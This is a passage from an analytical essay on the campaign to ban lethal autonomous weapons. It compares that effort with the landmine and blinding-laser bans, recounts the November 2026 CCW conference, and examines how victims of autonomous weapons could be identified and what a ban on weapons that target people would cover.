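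Hannon drew a different lesson on the day of the launch, 23 April 2013. In a statement for Mines Action Canada, he wrote that campaigners had learned from landmines "to not wait until there is a global crisis before taking action". He considered the Mine Ban Treaty a remarkable success, but armies had already used mines so widely that clearing them took enormous effort. States banned cluster munitions in 2008, before those weapons had spread as far, so the ban prevented more of the harm. A ban on autonomous weapons would go a step further by coming before anyone used them.

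Hannon also compared the weapons themselves. Once soldiers had planted a mine, nobody controlled whom it would hit or when, and he saw the same loss of control in autonomous weapons. The comparison is only partial because, unlike a mine, an autonomous weapon uses sensors and software to pick a target. A defender of autonomous weapons could argue that this makes them more discriminating than mines, and the United States has cited precision as a possible benefit.

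The delay that Hannon regretted in the landmine case also produced the amputees, hospital records and abandoned fields that campaigners used to persuade governments. A campaign that follows his lesson and acts before a crisis won't have such evidence, so it can't use the method of *The Coward's War*. Goose seems to have recognised this, because he cited the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as the model for the pre-emptive part of the plan.

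Neither Goose nor Hannon mentioned *The Coward's War* in these statements, and the campaign's account of its first year does not mention it either. Goose and Hannon invoked the landmine campaign as a whole. The idea that the 1991 report in particular served as a model is an interpretation, based on the people and publisher the two campaigns shared.

Campaigners also kept open the possibility of leaving the CCW, as supporters of a mine ban had done. Goose said in 2013 that the choice of forum was still open. Later that year Stop Killer Robots wrote that a treaty might come from a new CCW protocol or from negotiations outside the UN, and that this "really is not the question", though the choice of forum has since become one of the main issues.

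The threat to leave the CCW is now years old. When the CCW's 2021 review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, the campaign's Clare Conboy said she expected countries such as New Zealand or Austria to begin talks elsewhere, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). Verity Coyle, then at Amnesty International, urged committed states to lead "an external process". But the talks stayed in the CCW, and New Zealand and Austria brought their treaty proposal there in 2026.

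### The review conference of November 2026

In their 2026 proposal, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama sought 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for such a treaty. The seven countries proposed to build on a CCW expert group's report, which the group had adopted on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). They did not list the weapons to prohibit.

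That report was already a compromise. Human Rights Watch (2026) complained that Russia, the United States and others had removed references to the design and development of the weapons, to ethics, and to whether the weapons' behaviour was predictable and explainable. It still considered the text good enough to start negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, then suggested a slower timetable, with a draft protocol due in 2028.

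A large majority of governments favoured binding rules, though the counts vary. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count midway through the conference, and Løvold puts worldwide support at 130 countries. Since the CCW has only 128 members, some of which oppose a treaty, Løvold's figure must include countries outside the convention. Those countries have no vote in the CCW, but they could join a treaty negotiated elsewhere.

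The majority had little influence because the conference decided by consensus. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that the conference opened on 16 November and that Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Delegates spent the week in informal sessions to get around the veto. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

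Most of Russia's reported objections were procedural. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Some military powers argued, as Britain had in 2013, that existing humanitarian law was sufficient.

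This is a reasonable argument, because the law already forbids attacks that do not distinguish civilians from combatants, whatever weapon an army uses. But it does not fully explain what happened in Geneva. One draft would mainly have clarified or codified existing law and added new rules only where necessary. A state that only thought a treaty redundant would have little reason to oppose that draft, unless it feared that the negotiators would go further. ABC News offers a simpler explanation, that Russia and the United States want fewer restrictions on developing the weapons.

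*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority gave way during the last night. On Friday afternoon the text still provided for a "framework protocol", which would presumably have been binding. This then became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three.

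On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over 2027 and 2028. The decision does not specify whether the instrument will be binding.

The wording is only slightly stronger than that of earlier mandates. In 2021 the CCW told its experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to Stop Killer Robots. The 2023 mandate was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UNODA, 2025). Five years after the 2021 mandate, the experts are working on an instrument itself, and every member still has a veto.

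Those who had run the talks were fairly positive. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said the next two years should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which need regulation (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

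Campaigners were much less pleased. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Coyle, by then at Human Rights Watch, called it "disappointing". Their case is stronger on the text itself, because the conference dropped every phrase that would have committed states to binding rules. Thöni's hope depends on Russia and the United States agreeing in 2028 to what they refused in 2026.

### The choice of 1996 again

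Supporters of a mine ban faced a similar choice in May 1996. They accepted Canada's offer and signed a treaty about fourteen months after their first meeting in Ottawa. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch had a similar pace in mind when she dismissed the American request for five years and said that states could negotiate a treaty within fifteen months.

Ninety-seven states signed the Brussels declaration on a landmine ban in June 1997, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva. But the states in Brussels had committed themselves to negotiating a ban without the countries that refused, while the 98 were still working in a forum where opponents could veto a treaty.

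Several of them also seemed to fear failure more than a weak result. According to Stanciuc, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their positions in the final hours because they did not want to leave with nothing. An offer like Canada's would have given them an alternative. Because they had none, Russia could expect the majority to keep making concessions.

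The timing is also less favourable than in 1996, when the CCW had finished its work on mines for the time being and a government that wanted more had no reason to wait. The new mandate runs until 2028, which gives hesitant governments a respectable reason to stay. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* argued before the conference that the CCW had probably "exhausted its usefulness", and Løvold concluded afterwards that serious states would have to go elsewhere.

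No government appears to have started a separate process in the two weeks since the conference. The Norwegian-led Oslo Process produced the cluster munitions treaty outside the CCW. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that a counterpart would be possible only if the talks of 2027 and 2028 failed and the majority then had the will to leave. If he is right, a move like Canada's is unlikely before 2028.

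## Does a ban campaign need recorded victims, and can victims of autonomous weapons be identified?

By November 2026, campaigners had persuaded 98 states to support a treaty on autonomous weapons without a casualty count comparable to Cambodia's. Academics had expected the lack of victims to be a serious handicap. In *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, Horowitz and Macdonald (2017) found that Stop Killer Robots resembled the ICBL in its leadership, publicity and legal arguments, but thought a ban would be harder to get.

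They argued that photographs of maimed people and casualty statistics had shamed governments into acting on mines and had supported the legal case by showing whom the mines hurt. Campaigners could not offer such evidence against autonomous weapons, which might even spare civilians if they proved accurate and never acted from fatigue or revenge. Definition was also a problem. Governments agreed to ban mines before they settled exactly what the ban covered, but a treaty on autonomous weapons would almost certainly have to start with a definition, because some guided munitions arguably select their targets after launch.

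Horowitz and Macdonald thought military value might matter most. By the 1990s newer technology could do most of what mines did. Autonomous weapons might stop a swarm of missiles or keep fighting when radio links fail, and no government wants to give that up while its rivals keep it. The events of 2026 fit this view. The CCW's members agreed on a definition in September, but in November Russia and the United States still refused binding rules. It is unclear whether a casualty count would have changed their position.

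Casualties do not determine which weapons campaigners take up. *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) argues that experienced organisations chose autonomous weapons, which had no identifiable victims, because people who had worked together on mines and cluster munitions wanted a new issue that suited their skills, and competed to reach it first. Human Rights Watch initially dismissed the subject as "too science-fiction", but started work on it soon after Article 36, a small British group, publicly called for a ban in March 2012. By contrast, explosive weapons killed many civilians in Iraqi towns in 2003, but a campaign against their use in populated areas began only in 2011.

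Persuading governments is different from starting a campaign. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen themselves say that the humanitarian case against mines and cluster munitions depended on documenting many civilian victims.

### Mines, lasers and autonomy

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) compare autonomous weapons with mines and with blinding lasers, which the CCW's members banned in 1995. They say hospital data published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights revealed the extent of the harm from mines. Photographs then showed individual victims. The table summarises their comparison.

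| | Antipersonnel mines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic injury | Loss of a limb | Permanent blindness | None |
| Evidence of harm | Hospital data, photographs, survivors | Expert findings, blindness from earlier wars | No casualty data or pictures of victims |
| Message | Mines maim civilians | Blinding is cruel | "Killer robots", which sounds futuristic |
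| Legal basis | Duty to distinguish civilians from combatants | Ban on unnecessary suffering | Human control, not yet a binding principle |
| Object of the ban | A recognisable weapon | A recognisable weapon | A function that many weapons can have |
| Leading states | Canada | Sweden and France | None, with 30 supporters in the CCW |
| Forum | Outside the CCW | The CCW | The CCW, with talk of leaving |

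Rosert and Sauer concluded that a strategy copied from earlier campaigns was unlikely to work. They were especially wary of the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because better software might make it false. They recommended arguing that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity. In an earlier article, *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, they also objected that the argument from civilian harm implies that such weapons may attack soldiers freely.

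They also wanted a treaty to require human control instead of listing forbidden machines, because such a requirement is better suited to regulating a function than a ban on a type of weapon is. They suggested that the CCW decide by majority vote, since consensus is a tradition that the convention does not strictly require.

The dignity argument does not depend on a casualty count, because it holds that a machine would wrong a soldier it killed accurately as much as a civilian it killed by mistake. Its weakness is that casualty records cannot be used to persuade someone who sees little difference between being killed by software and being killed by a pilot. The public seems receptive to the argument. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) cites a global survey in which opponents' most common objection was that machines should not be allowed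 to kill. But public support for the mine ban did not persuade Russia or India to sign it.

Part of the comparison is out of date. Rosert and Sauer thought there were too few supporters and that active states in the global South had failed to form a coalition with Western ones. Without any recorded victims, support in the CCW has since more than tripled, and Western and Latin American states made a joint proposal in 2026. The leading military powers never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, even though mines had recorded victims. A casualty count might now help most by making the existing supporters impatient enough to negotiate without the others.

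### How good a precedent is the laser ban?

Campaigners reply that a ban which waits for casualties comes too late to prevent them. Human Rights Watch (2016) wanted states to prohibit fully autonomous weapons before they entered arsenals. Its main precedent is the CCW's protocol on lasers designed to blind people permanently, which it set out for diplomats in a 2015 memorandum, *Precedent for Preemption*.

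The laser campaign did have medical evidence. Sweden and Switzerland took up the idea of a ban in 1986, and the Red Cross held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 on the technical, medical, psychological and legal questions. According to Rosert and Sauer, supporters of a ban could point out that a laser might damage eye tissue beyond surgical repair, and that no artificial eye could restore sight. For its public campaign, the Red Cross used photographs of soldiers blinded by poison gas in the First World War. It had no count of laser victims, but it could show what they would suffer. Autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury that campaigners could illustrate in this way.

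The ban came before widespread use, but sources disagree about whether it came before any use. Human Rights Watch wrote that armies had never produced the weapons or used them in a conflict, and China praised the protocol in 1996 for prohibiting a weapon before its use. But Rosert and Sauer report that some variants had already appeared on the battlefield. The accounts may differ over whether to count lasers meant to dazzle people or damage sensors.

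Armies gave up very little. France and Germany wanted to prohibit deliberate blinding as a method of warfare, but the United States and Britain wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and the narrower prohibition prevailed. Armies could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable optical equipment, even if a beam sometimes blinded someone by accident. The United States had made its support conditional on keeping these uses.

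Human Rights Watch cites this to reassure readers that a ban can leave related technology alone. It also concedes that blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare", while autonomous weapons could transform it. It argues that this difference makes a ban more urgent. It may be right, but governments would also be giving up far more, so the laser precedent is little guide to whether they would agree.

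A better parallel is how quickly the weapons could spread. The Red Cross warned in 1995 that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Experts at its 1991 meeting thought rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. According to Human Rights Watch, such reasoning helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. Cheap autonomous drones could give powerful states the same reason to accept limits, but only if they expected their rivals to comply.

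Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, argued against any ban on autonomous weapons in a 2013 essay. In the early 1990s Anderson had directed Human Rights Watch's Arms Project, which worked on *Landmines: A Deadly Legacy*. He and Waxman expected armies to automate one function after another, with no clear point at which a weapon became autonomous. They doubted that a ban would hold, and they feared it would rule out weapons that might harm fewer civilians than human soldiers do. They preferred that states develop standards under the existing laws of war.

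Their point about gradual change is a problem for a pre-emptive ban, because there may be no obvious moment before the weapon exists. It is a weaker objection to rules on human control, which could apply however the technology develops. The hope that autonomous weapons will kill fewer civilians is as hard to test as the campaigners' fears, because someone would have to know which strikes were autonomous. Supporters of the weapons therefore need good records as much as opponents do.

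### Proving who chose the target

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2026) counts mines as autonomous weapons, though unsophisticated ones. By this definition, the amputees whom Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights counted in 1991 were victims of autonomous weapons. Nobody had to prove that the mines had acted autonomously, because mines cannot work any other way.

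Many drones can fly under a pilot's control in one attack and select their own target in the next. A surgeon can often recognise a mine wound and record it in a logbook, but a drone's explosive does the same damage whether a person or software aimed it. Logbooks like those that supplied Cobey's numbers could therefore show how many people drones had injured, but not how many of them software had chosen as targets.

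Investigators would have to rely on other evidence, such as remnants of the weapon, from which an engineer such as McGrath can identify the model. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, so a length of cable near the wreck suggests that a person was flying. The maker's specifications can show whether the model is able to select targets itself. If that is its only mode, the specifications may be enough to establish that the weapon selected the target. Rosert and Sauer give the Harpy, a munition that circles until it finds a target, as an example of a fully autonomous weapon already in service. If a weapon has several modes, the specifications don't show which one was used.

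Software logs would be the best evidence, if they recorded when an operator designated a target or gave permission to fire. But a drone that explodes on impact may destroy its own log, and the army under investigation probably holds any other copy. The operators could testify about which mode they used, but they might have reason to blame the machine for an unlawful killing or to exaggerate what it can do. Victims' testimony would help less than it did in Cambodia, because someone who survives a drone strike usually doesn't know how the drone selected its target.

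A treaty could make it easier to identify victims of autonomous weapons. According to ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the experts' draft of July 2026 would have required the weapons' operation to be traceable and explainable. That could have obliged armies to keep the records an investigator needs. But the September report does not include the references to explainability.

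A small error rate would also matter more than it did in 1991. Suppose drones carry out 1,000 strikes, of which 20 are autonomous, and investigators classify 95 percent of each kind correctly. They would identify 19 of the 20 autonomous strikes but also mislabel 49 of the 980 piloted ones. Their list would contain 68 cases, more than three times the true number, and nearly three quarters of them would be wrong. A defence ministry could discredit the whole list by exposing only a few of these errors.

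Deaths in strikes planned with decision-support software need a separate count. Such software may recommend a target, but a person approves the attack, so the Red Cross leaves it outside its definition of autonomous weapons. An officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds may be exercising very little judgement, which is a serious problem. But if campaigners added those deaths to a count of autonomous killings, the count would include deaths that did not involve the weapons they want to ban.

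### What have investigators established?

Autonomous weapons are in use. According to the Red Cross, armies typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present. A human supervisor can usually step in. Weapons used this way are known to be autonomous, but they cause few civilian casualties that a campaign could count.

The best-known possible case of an autonomous weapon attacking people comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive, during fighting the year before. The panel classed the drone as a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that such systems could attack without a data link to an operator. However, the panel did not show that any particular Kargu-2 had selected its own target, or identify anyone killed in that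 way. The manufacturer's chief executive later said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button.

In Ukraine the casualties are beyond dispute, but the autonomy of the weapons is usually partial or unproven. Many drones have software that takes over the last part of the flight after a pilot has locked on to a target, so that jamming does not stop the attack. This software does not make them autonomous weapons under the Red Cross definition, because a person chooses the target.

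Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 raises the same difficulty. Ukraine's security service said that some drones switched to artificial intelligence when they lost their signal, and then followed a planned route to a designated target. If so, the software guided the drones to parked aircraft that people had already chosen, and did not select any person to kill.

In November 2026, ABC News reported activists' claims that autonomous weapons were in limited use. The claims are plausible, since the technology exists and jamming gives armies a strong reason to use it. But they are too general to identify the victims or the strikes, and a casualty count would need both.

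### A ban on weapons that target people

Some campaigners have long wanted a specific rule for autonomous weapons that target people. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) called for one but warned that it would not be enough by itself. Stop Killer Robots cites the Mine Ban Treaty as a precedent for prohibiting weapons whose sensors target people. Article 36 (2025) complained that a draft circulated by the CCW's experts in early 2025 lacked "a strong engagement" with the problems of antipersonnel systems.

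The draft of July 2026 still had no such prohibition. In August the Red Cross proposed one covering any autonomous weapon designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the usual definition of an antipersonnel mine. The proposed ban would also cover a weapon whose target profile, the pattern its software looks for, represents people in some other way.

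The Red Cross found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk breaking the law. A soldier may be wounded or try to surrender just before a strike. The Red Cross also feared that police forces would adopt the weapons and that armed groups would acquire or modify them.

The ICRC (2026) regretted that the November conference had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC, 2026), published on the ICRC's law blog less than two weeks later, on 3 December, calls for states to return to a specific ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons.

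Weapons in this narrower category should be easier to document, because a ban on their design would not depend on proving what happened in a strike. An investigator who recovered an intact drone could look for software that recognises people, and a sales brochure might advertise it. Similarly, a member of the Mine Ban Treaty breaks it by producing new antipersonnel mines, even if no one has stepped on one. But an army could add a human target profile to a drone in a software update and delete it before an inspection, whereas a mine's purpose is built into its casing and fuse.

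Counting the victims would be no easier, since their wounds would still look like those from a piloted drone. The count would also leave out people killed when a weapon attacked their vehicle. The Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use for a time and then return to ordinary service. An autonomous weapon might still treat the bus as a target, but its passengers would not count as victims of a weapon designed to target people. To protect them, the Red Cross proposed a second rule limiting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.
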